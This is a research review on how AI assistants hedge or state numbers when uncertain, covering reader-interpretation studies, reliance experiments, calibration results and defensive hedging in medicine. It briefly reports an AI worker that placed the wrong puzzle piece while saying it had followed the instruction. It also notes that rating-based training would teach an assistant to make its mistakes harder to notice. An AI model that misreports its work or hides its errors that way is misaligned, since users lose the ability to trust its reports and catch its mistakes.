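Terranova and colleagues kept more of this disagreement in their study of seven languages. Seven to ten native speakers of each language read answers written by GPT-5 mini and marked the lowest and highest confidence that the wording suggested. The ranges averaged 23 points wide for English answers and 29 for Hindi ones.

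For 11% of the answers, the readers fell into separate groups whose ranges didn't touch. English examples included "I guess d." and "There's a chance this is correct". In Japanese this happened with a quarter of the answers, often ones with two hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers thought the second hedge left almost no confidence, while others still saw a moderate amount.

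The averages also differed between languages. Compared with English, French and German speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful answers as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most confident answers as less confident. The groups were small, and GPT-5 mini rather than a native speaker wrote the sentences. Still, a developer who tunes an assistant's hedges on English readers can't assume that translated hedges will convey the same confidence.

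Terranova and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to predict people's ratings. Its predictions were off by 18 points on average, compared with 7.5 for a simple search for the most similar sentences that people had already rated. In both this study and Tao's, people's ratings were a better guide to how readers understand a hedge than a language model's judgement, so developers who want to know how an assistant's hedges come across should ask readers.

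### Who wants words and who wants numbers

Teigen and Brun noticed in 1988 that physicians preferred to give probabilities in words, while patients preferred to receive them as numbers. Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Andreadis and colleagues found recorded preferences for 12 groups of patients or other laypeople. In 10 of those groups, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words.

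Doctors often don't give patients numbers. In one survey that the review cites, about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another, family physicians used numbers or charts in 27% of visits where they described the risk of heart disease.

Speakers prefer words like "unlikely" because they know roughly what they mean by them and risk less if things turn out badly. Listeners, who have to guess the meaning and live with the result, prefer numbers. OpenAI's default follows the speaker's preference by expressing uncertainty in everyday language unless the user asks for figures.

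People who prefer numbers don't necessarily trust them more. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, a percentage under the answer produced the lowest initial trust of the six designs tested and a simple label the highest, though the differences were small. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood-pressure drug.

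### The case for words and the case for numbers

Many patients have trouble with percentages, which is a good reason to write "1 in 1,000 people" instead of "0.1%", or to say which option is better given the number. It is a reason to use words alone only if people with low numeracy make better choices with words, and a preference for simple language doesn't show that they do. Words can also produce larger errors, since a reader who confuses 0.1% with 1% will misjudge a risk tenfold, while the drug-label studies show that "rare" can produce a hundredfold error.

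Using a hedge word to avoid false precision hides the imprecision and makes it worse, because it adds the reader's uncertainty about the word to the adviser's uncertainty about the event. A rounded figure or a range avoids most of this.

Numbers are also ambiguous when the assistant doesn't say what they describe. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people understood "85% confidence" in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A statement such as "There is a 15% chance that you miss the second flight" avoids most of this confusion because it names the event.

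The most serious objection to numbers is that a model's figures may be inaccurate. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 variants of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the percentages the models stated were less well calibrated than their hedges and every other signal in the comparison. The models also favoured multiples of five.

Tao and colleagues found more mixed results on open questions. The table compares answers where the models hedged when uncertain with answers where they gave their confidence as a number. For the hedged answers, confidence means how sure the answer would sound to an average reader.

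| Model | Questions | Calibration error, words | Calibration error, numbers | Discrimination, words | Discrimination, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| | PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
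| | PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The words were better calibrated in four of the six rows. The numbers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones in five rows and tied with the words in the sixth. A developer who can check answers against the truth should therefore start with the numbers, because poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination.

Until someone makes that correction, words may mislead the average reader less than numbers do, but the calibration error for words leaves out the differences between readers. All of these figures concern confidence in an answer to a factual question, so they don't show how well a model can estimate the chance of an event like a missed flight. There, even a rough estimate may be enough for the traveller to judge correctly whether the chance is above or below 30%.

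The reading experiments most strongly support giving both a word and a number. The number limits how far readers can stray from the intended meaning, and the word helps those who don't know whether 15% is a lot. But the choice of word can still push readers toward or away from a decision. "A small chance (15%)" may encourage a purchase that "unlikely (15%)" discourages, though an attentive reader can at least see from the number that both phrases describe the same probability.

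The evidence gives assistants little reason to avoid numbers by default when stating the probability of an event. People interpret hedge words too differently, and most say they want numbers. Avoiding numbers is easier to defend when an assistant is expressing confidence in its own statements, because users misunderstand these percentages and models often give inaccurate ones. Neither set of studies shows which format leads to better decisions.

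### What a trial would have to measure

Warren and colleagues showed people one screenshot and asked them for ratings of accuracy, trust and general impression. Across the designs that showed a confidence level, "high" rather than "low" raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. We can't tell from these ratings whether such a small change would affect anyone's decision. A useful trial would randomly assign people to an assistant that expresses the same risks in words, numbers or both, and then let them make choices with money at stake.

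The trial would need to record both how people read the risk and what they do. Someone may read "unlikely" correctly as 20% and still buy the later flight because the word made them nervous, or misread it as 10% and make the right choice anyway. Asking everybody for a number before they choose could lead the words group to think in numbers too, so the researchers should ask some participants only afterwards.

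Studies comparing formats should also measure how much wrong choices cost. If the risk of missing a short connection is 10%, buying the later flight wastes €60 on average. If the risk is 40%, keeping the short connection wastes €30 on average. One format could therefore produce more correct choices than another and still lose people more money.

The trial would have to vary the risks and prices so that some risks lie close to the threshold and others far from it. If it used only risks of 2% and 95%, almost any wording would be good enough. It would also need common and rare events, mild and serious ones, and both phrases that suggest the event will happen and phrases that suggest it won't, because each of these differences can change how people read a word.

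A fair comparison of hedge words and numbers needs two versions. In one, the assistant conveys the true risk, which tests the format alone. In the other, it conveys the model's own estimate, errors included, as a real assistant would have to. Numbers could easily lead to better decisions than hedge words in the first version but worse ones in the second. Each participant should also make a series of choices and see how they turn out, since regular users might learn what a particular assistant means by "likely".

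Finally, the researchers would have to measure numeracy beforehand and recruit enough people who struggle with numbers. Suppose 60% of people choose well with words and 70% with numbers. With 500 people in each group making one choice each, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. For the least numerate fifth, with 100 people in each group, it would be about 13 points, which is too wide to show whether numbers help or harm them. These are the people for whose sake advisers most often avoid numbers.

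## Whether hedges help people rely on the right answers

A hedge can make people trust an assistant less without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it matters which answers people stop accepting.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right, and its users accept 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They accept 60 right answers and reject 5 wrong ones, which makes 65 good decisions. If the assistant then starts every answer with "I'm not sure, but" and both acceptance rates fall to 60%, users accept 45 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones. They believe five fewer wrong answers but make only 55 good decisions. If the assistant had been right only 25 times, the same hedging would have raised good decisions from 35 to 45.

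If a share *p* of the answers is right and acceptance falls by *d* for right and wrong answers alike, the share of good decisions changes by *d* × (1 − 2*p*). The change is zero when the assistant is right half the time. Most experiments on hedging use an assistant that is right about half the time, so that nobody can score well by always agreeing with it. This design is sensible, but it makes general distrust look harmless, even though the same distrust would lead to more bad decisions with an assistant that is usually right.

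### First-person and impersonal hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. A fourth group had no assistant, and everyone could search the web. The assistant was right on four of the eight questions. It never hedged for one group. For the other two, it hedged half of its answers, chosen at random, using first-person wording for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

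| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right answers when the assistant was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right answers when the assistant was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
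| Willingness to use the assistant (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9. Since the assistant was right half the time, distrusting all its answers equally would have left accuracy unchanged, so people must have rejected mainly wrong answers. The hedges can't have indicated which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed them at random. Participants seem to have found out for themselves, as those in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones.

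The first-person hedges may also have worked as a general warning. When the assistant was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group got 44% of the answers right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group showed no such difference.

These gains might not carry over to a more accurate assistant. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3 to 4 points when it was right. At those rates, hedges placed at random would stop helping once the assistant was right about 70% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 12 on right ones, so they would stop helping once the assistant was right about 57% of the time. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to an assistant they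 had learned to trust.

The impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on overall agreement or accuracy. But neither measure differed significantly between the impersonal and first-person groups, so the evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear" is weak. The clearest difference between the groups was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the assistant again. One participant called it "very non-committal".

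Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people in the hedged groups why they thought the assistant expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice, and users who see a hedge as a legal formality have little reason to check the answer.

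Hedging undid most of the harm from a poor assistant, but that assistant still wasn't worth using, because the people without an assistant did at least as well as any other group and took the least time.

### Spotting a doubtful answer without having a better one

People who correctly judge that an answer is doubtful may still be unable to improve on it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

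In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. Their internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance, so most of the information in those probabilities about which answers were right did not reach them.

In the second experiment, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was. People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with this wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation may therefore partly offset a hedge in the first sentence.

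The researchers then simulated an assistant with well-matched hedges by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), presented this as a way to help users judge how reliable a model is.

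But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, the matched wording didn't make those answers more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They had no specialist knowledge, and the task was to combine what they knew with the model's response.

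This probably explains much of the difference from the medical experiment, where people could search the web. Someone who can't look up the answer may do no better by trusting their own guess.

### Hedges on a partner's mistakes

The most detailed evidence on which answers AI systems hedge comes from a puzzle game. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses recordings of games in which a person and an AI system rebuild a pattern together. The person, called the Helper, sees the target pattern but not the available pieces. The AI Worker, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target. The Helper might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when there are two, and the Worker might place the wrong one and report that it has followed the instruction.

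In the human study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read such recordings from the Helper's side. After each of the Worker's messages, they could accept the placement, have it undone, ask the Worker to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The Worker had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of placements. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
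|---|---|---|
| The Worker's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the Worker's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the Worker's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. Describing the piece, even without a hedge, cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged, because the Helper could compare the description with what they had asked for. A stated assumption such as "I'm assuming you have a suitcase to check" could help the traveller in the same way.

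For the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge 36 wrong placements and no right ones. People accepted those 36 placements 34% of the time, down from 59% in the version that had only descriptions. They accepted right placements 74% of the time, down from 79%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw these hedges detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

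Acceptance of the wrong placements without a hedge also fell, from 51% to 37%. As in the medical experiment, seeing some hedges may have made people more careful in general.

No real assistant could hedge this way, because an assistant that knew it had chosen the wrong piece could choose another. The result is better read as an upper limit on how much a few perfectly placed hedges can help. Even with such hedges, people accepted a third of the placements that came with a warning.

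### Hedges from the system's own uncertainty

The fourth version tested something a developer could build. In a separate request, the researchers asked the model to divide its belief among the 24 pieces, then measured how spread out the answer was with a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece. They added a hedge whenever *H* was above 1.34, about the value when the model splits its probability equally among four pieces. They chose this threshold so that hedges would be roughly as common as mistakes were in the model's original turns.

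This rule hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedges were on mistakes. The table compares people who saw these hedges with people who saw only the descriptions.

| Placement | Accepted with description only | Accepted in the group with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge (29) | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with a hedge (13) | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, no hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, no hedge | 69% | 72% |

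If one person judged each of the 42 hedged placements once, the hedges would prevent 29 × 0.16 = 4.6 acceptances of wrong placements and 13 × 0.38 = 4.9 acceptances of correct ones, so the benefit and harm almost cancel. The balance gets slightly worse if we include wrong placements without hedges. Acceptance of those rose by 6 points, so people would accept another 0.6 of them for every ten.

This sum is only an illustration. The fall from 57% to 41% was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not separately test the drop in false alarms, which involves just 13 placements. With a few different recordings, the sum could come out either way.

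The hedges also seem to have made people rely less on what they learned from the descriptions, so that they rejected placements they had good grounds to accept. With descriptions alone, people accepted the 13 right placements 30 percentage points more often than the 29 wrong ones. When all 42 also had hedges, the gap shrank to 8 points.

Of the 42 hedges, 29 fell on wrong placements, a precision of 69%. About 64% of all placements in the study were wrong, so hedges scattered at random would have landed on about 27 mistakes. The model's stated belief had a discrimination of 0.65 across all the recorded games, but 0.50 on the placements used in this study, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore shows what happens when hedges carry almost no information, and more informative hedges might have led to a better result.

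Poelitz and colleagues also tested why the signal was weak. When they made the instructions vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty. When they instead added similar-looking pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often shifted their belief to one of the lookalikes, with about as much confidence as they had placed in the right piece, so a hedge based on their uncertainty would not flag the mistake.

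### How precise the hedges need to be

The same figures give a rough target for hedging. If a hedge lowers acceptance by 16 points on wrong answers and by 38 on right ones, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, hedging breaks even when a share *q* of the hedges is on wrong answers:

16*q* = 38(1 − *q*), so *q* = 38/54, or about 70%

That target gets harder to reach as an assistant improves, because it makes fewer mistakes to hedge. In the same puzzle task, the newer GPT-5.5 placed the wrong piece only 33% of the time. Its uncertainty also predicted its mistakes better, with a discrimination of 0.66. Hedging whenever its uncertainty was above the median would mark 68% of its wrong placements and 41% of its right ones, which is about 23 useful hedges and 27 false alarms per 100 placements. If people reacted as they did in the study, these hedges would stop them from accepting about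 4 wrong placements and about 10 right ones.

Better signals exist for questions of fact. Yona and colleagues cite a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers and reached an average discrimination of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Suppose an assistant with that score gets 25 of 100 answers wrong, and its confidence scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. For 70% of its hedges to be on wrong answers, it could hedge only the nine or so answers it was least confident in. About six of those would be wrong, and the other 19 wrong answers would have no hedge.

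The target falls if people react more sensibly to hedges or if accepting a mistake does more harm than questioning a right answer. In the puzzle study, a false alarm often did little harm. People who saw the model's own hedges had placements undone no more often than people who saw only descriptions, but they gave more specific instructions in 19% of cases, compared with 11%. An unnecessary clarification wastes a little time but doesn't create a new mistake, as undoing a right placement does.

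The precision of the hedges matters most to people who can't practically check every answer, and hardly at all to the student with the visa question, who should check almost every time anyway.

People may not prefer the assistant that helps them most. Poelitz and colleagues asked participants to rate how smooth the interaction had been. The original messages scored highest, at 4.08 out of 5, even though participants who saw them could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The version with well-placed hedges scored 3.29. Training an assistant on such ratings would teach it to make its mistakes harder to notice.

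### Showing uncertainty in more detail

A single hedge doesn't tell readers which part of a long answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers with no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each, and a fourth saw the answer with the less certain words shaded red.

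| | No display | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the assistant about 6 points more often, whether it was right or wrong. A display of uncertainty can evidently make an answer more persuasive, perhaps because mostly unshaded text looks as though it has been checked.

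The diagram led people to check the answers less often. They clicked on the assistant's links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. People who saw it were about as accurate as the group without a display, so it may have spared them some unnecessary checks. But they didn't finish significantly faster, and they were less confident in their own answers.

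The three displays differed in their graphics as well as their level of detail, and the scores for words came from a different source than the scores for the other two. The shading might have had a different effect if it had marked mistakes more accurately.

Simple labels also have small effects. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a "high" confidence level slightly raised accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers alike. People rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, so most could hardly tell the difference.

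Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label made no detectable difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The fall was larger when the stated confidence had been high. This suggests that seeing an assistant's mistakes will soon influence users more than its labels do, at least in how they rate their trust.

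In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they reported checking answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### What people learn with practice

Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn how reliable its hedges are. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. In each round, players could rely on an assistant called Marvin or say they would look up the answer. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look it up earned nothing.

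In a first test without feedback, 25 people saw only the openings of Marvin's answers. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, on plain statements about as often, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time. An assistant will therefore sound sure of a wrong answer if it states it plainly, as the five models in the preregistered study of factual questions did with most of their wrong answers.

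Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. For one group, Marvin hedged only wrong answers and sounded sure only of right ones, and players made the best choice 97% of the time. For the other two, Marvin broke this pattern five times in the first 20 rounds and followed it in the remaining 30.

For one group, the five misleading answers were hedged but right. Players made the best choice 66% of the time in those early rounds and 98% afterwards. For the other group, the five misleading answers were confident but wrong. These players made the best choice 76% of the time at first, but only 86% in the last 30 rounds. They had also begun to rely on hedged answers slightly more often, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Unlike needless hedges, misplaced confidence did lasting damage to how players interpreted Marvin's other signals.

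The best policy for the second group in the early rounds was to accept every confident answer. Because 66% of these answers were right, relying on one earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average. The group accepted 81% of them, which Zhou and colleagues describe as relying too much, but that description is doubtful under the game's rules. Players only needed to know whether confident answers were right more than half the time, and they would have scored lower if they had accepted only 66% of them.

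People can also learn to correct an assistant that is consistently too confident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch a cloud of moving dots for one second, then read an AI system's guess about which colour was most common and its confidence in that guess, from 0% to 100%. People then decided whether the guess was right. The dots were evenly split between colours, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, people learned whether they had judged correctly.

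| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced around 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher scores on wrong guesses | 42% | 69% |

People learned almost perfectly to discount scores that were too high. Reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the participants in that group never learned to use them well. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the same formula that Yeh and colleagues fitted by computer to a model's confidence, but here people make the correction in their heads. One number in the formula represents how much people trust the system in general, and another represents how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both shift a little after each right or wrong guess. At the start, people trusted the system more than its scores suggested, taking a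 stated 50% to mean about 65%.

The scores in this experiment were far more informative than a real assistant's. Someone who used them perfectly could judge 97% of the guesses correctly, and the scores' discrimination, calculated from the published settings, was above 0.99. People would have little to learn from hedges that separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The shifts in meaning that Liu and Cohan found between subjects would make learning even harder.

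Feedback is also scarce outside an experiment. Marvin's players learned the truth within seconds. The traveller learns within days whether the connection worked, but someone who follows pension advice may wait decades to learn whether it was right, and someone who turns down good advice may never learn that it was good.

### Real stakes and the missing trial

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. In the medical experiments, people answered questions about somebody else's health for a fixed payment or an hourly rate. Marvin's players collected points, and participants in the dot experiment earned one cent for each correct judgement. The people who read the puzzle recordings couldn't change what the Worker did. Someone with their own money or health at risk might check more carefully after a hedge, or might be more likely to reject a right answer out of fear.

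Only the Marvin game and the dots game tested repeated use with feedback, and each lasted 50 rounds in one sitting. In both, the researchers decided how confidence would relate to the truth. The experiment that placed hedges according to a model's own uncertainty gave participants no feedback.

Like the trial of words against numbers, the missing trial would need choices with money at stake. It would also follow people for several weeks as they used an assistant that was right as often as current ones and whose answers they could pay to check. One group would see no hedges, a second would see the hedges the model itself produced, and a third would see the same number of hedges placed at random. A fourth could see committed estimates. If the model's own hedges worked no better than random ones, any benefit would have come from making people more cautious in general, which a standing notice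 might do just as well.

The researchers would have to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, which requires many decisions. They would need about 400 decisions on hedged wrong answers in each group to measure a 16-point drop in acceptance to within 7 points. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and hedges half of its mistakes, that takes 8,000 decisions per group, or 400 people making 20 decisions each. The researchers would need even more if some people are more trusting than others, because 20 decisions from one person would provide less information than one decision from each of 20 people.

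## Who bears the loss when hedged advice goes wrong

Suppose the traveller with the tight connection hears "You'll probably make it", misses the second flight and pays €300 for a new ticket. The traveller would have lost the same €300 if the assistant had said "You'll make it." The user usually bears the financial or physical risk with or without a hedge. Vague hedging passes that risk to the user, as critics say it does, only if somebody else, such as the assistant's developer, would otherwise have had to pay.

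A vague hedge can make the loss more likely, because a traveller who knew that the risk was 40% would have bought the later flight. When the same hedge is used for different levels of risk, nobody else benefits from the traveller's loss.

Hedging can shift blame for bad advice from the assistant to the user. A traveller who is told "You'll probably make it" and doesn't has a weaker complaint than one who was told "You'll make it."

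Hedged advice can also shift the work of checking to the user, as when an assistant tells a traveller, "Please check with your airline." Sometimes only the traveller can check, because the booking details are in their email. But if the assistant could have looked up the rule itself, every user has to do the search it skipped. This takes the student with the visa question ten minutes, so a thousand such students would spend about 167 hours.

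### Blame after a failed forecast

Experiments suggest that using the word "unlikely" harms advisers who turn out to be wrong, although many advisers seem to expect vague words to protect them. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark showed 291 people a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would travel 3.5 km. The forecast was worded as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both, in either order. People rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

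The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20%" alone. The loss was also significantly greater with "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than with the number alone. Jenkins and her colleagues cite earlier work in which people often used "unlikely" for outcomes that had never happened, but almost stopped doing so when a number came before the word. An assistant that gives both should therefore probably start with the number.

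In a second experiment, 243 people considered a flood or forest fire, and "10–30%" protected the expert as well as "20%" did. In a third, with 246 people, a narrower range made no significant difference. This offers some reassurance to advisers who worry that a range looks evasive. But the wording didn't clearly change what people would do. It had no significant effect on whether they would evacuate a city in the first experiment, or on what they would pay for insurance in the second.

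None of these experiments measured blame directly. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Nathan Dieckmann and others that did, using forecasts of a terrorist attack. When the forecast failed, people blamed the analyst less if the analyst had given a range rather than a single percentage.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also covers forecasts that turn out right. Participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. After learning what the stock did, they rated the forecast's accuracy, the blame or credit the adviser deserved, and their trust in the adviser. Collins and Mandel averaged the three ratings, and the table gives the difference between forecasts in words and forecasts in numbers, in standard deviations.

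| Forecast that the stock will rise | What happened | Better for the adviser | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | It rose | The number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | It fell | The word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Either | No clear difference | – | – |

Advisers who said "unlikely" got more blame after a miss and more credit after a success than those who gave a number. Successes are more common, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. Weighting by those odds gives the word an average advantage of 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.45 standard deviations, in the first experiment, and about 0.15 in the second, where the number was 25%. So "unlikely" may be better for an adviser's average reputation, but an adviser who fears a single memorable failure may prefer the number.

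Collins and Mandel think people judge the advice they hear in a forecast more than the forecast itself. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy", whereas "a 20% chance of rising" could suggest either buying or not buying. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris (2018) similarly found that, among phrases without numbers, people rated a forecast as less correct when its wording had drawn attention to the outcome that didn't happen.

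Advisers have an incentive to choose wording that protects them from blame, even if it leads to worse decisions. If a traveller misses a flight, "There was a small chance you'd miss it" will look better than "You were unlikely to miss it." But the first phrase may persuade travellers to buy a later flight they don't need. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast from the advice, using numbers for the forecast and giving reasons for the advice.

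The participants judged one invented adviser each and had no money at stake. In the second experiment, they took "unlikely" to mean a 48% chance on average, far above the usual 20% or so, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. "Unlikely" also commits the adviser to a fairly clear position. Neither team tested "it depends" or "it might", which don't favor any particular choice and so may attract less blame.

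A vague hedge may reduce trust in the adviser before anyone knows the outcome. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which people trusted information less when it came with a general statement that uncertainty existed than when it came with a numerical range. The general statement lowered trust in the source in only one of the studies.

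### Defensive hedging in medicine

Radiologists interpret scans for other doctors, who decide what to do, and they have argued about hedging for decades. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, quotes a spoof news story about a "master radiologist" who lists every known disorder as a possible explanation and ends with "Clinical correlation required". Brady thinks nearly all radiologists avoid commitment at times.

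*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists several reasons radiologists hedge: real uncertainty, difficult cases, fear of legal trouble, a wish to soften bad news and a wish to leave room for a later reinterpretation. A reader who sees "possible fracture" can't tell which of these reasons applies.

Interviews can separate them to some extent. In *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, all the participants, who perform ultrasound scans, said fear of litigation influenced their work. Many felt they had to write ambiguously to reduce legal risk. One said, "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive".

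Fear of lawyers may also be a convenient explanation for defensive practice. The full title of *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice* includes the remark that this fear is easier to talk about than fear of looking bad. In the study, "hedging" means actions such as ordering a test or a referral "just in case". Patients bear the discomfort and expense of this clinically unjustified care.

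McCoubrie (2026), a British radiologist, writes in the review *The rules of actionable reporting* that vague reports leave doctors not knowing what action to take. Doctors ignore radiologists' recommendations in 20% to 50% of cases, and follow them more often when the wording is absolute than when it is conditional. This doesn't prove that firm wording helps patients, because doctors may also be quicker to follow a firm recommendation that is wrong.

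McCoubrie also writes that defensive hedging doesn't protect radiologists from liability. He cites a 2019 article by the radiologist Jonathan Mezrich, which Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology* describes as an overview with advice, so it is weak evidence of how courts behave. His better reason is that poor communication is one of the more common causes of lawsuits in radiology, and most of those suits arise because the radiologist failed to stress that a finding was urgent or unexpected. A vague report could easily contribute to that failure.

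Flagging everything doesn't work well either. McCoubrie cites a study in which 46% of emergency reports contained a finding that would need an alert under American guidelines. Doctors who receive that many alerts may start to miss the serious ones, much as users may stop noticing a warning that an AI assistant attaches to every answer.

McCoubrie cites radiologists who would give direct instructions only for emergencies and clear-cut findings, and otherwise write "may consider", because the referring doctor knows the patient. General practitioners tend to welcome specific advice more than specialists do. People who use AI assistants usually know less medicine than a general practitioner, so they probably need specific advice even more.

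### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should give helpful information on matters such as law, medicine and finance without giving regulated advice, keep any disclaimer concise, and recommend a professional when appropriate. This rule could protect users from unqualified advice, OpenAI from complaints about it, or both.

By 2025, chatbots had nearly stopped including disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released since 2022 500 medical questions from web searches, three times each. They counted a disclaimer when the model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4%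 for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The decline was less smooth than these averages suggest. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

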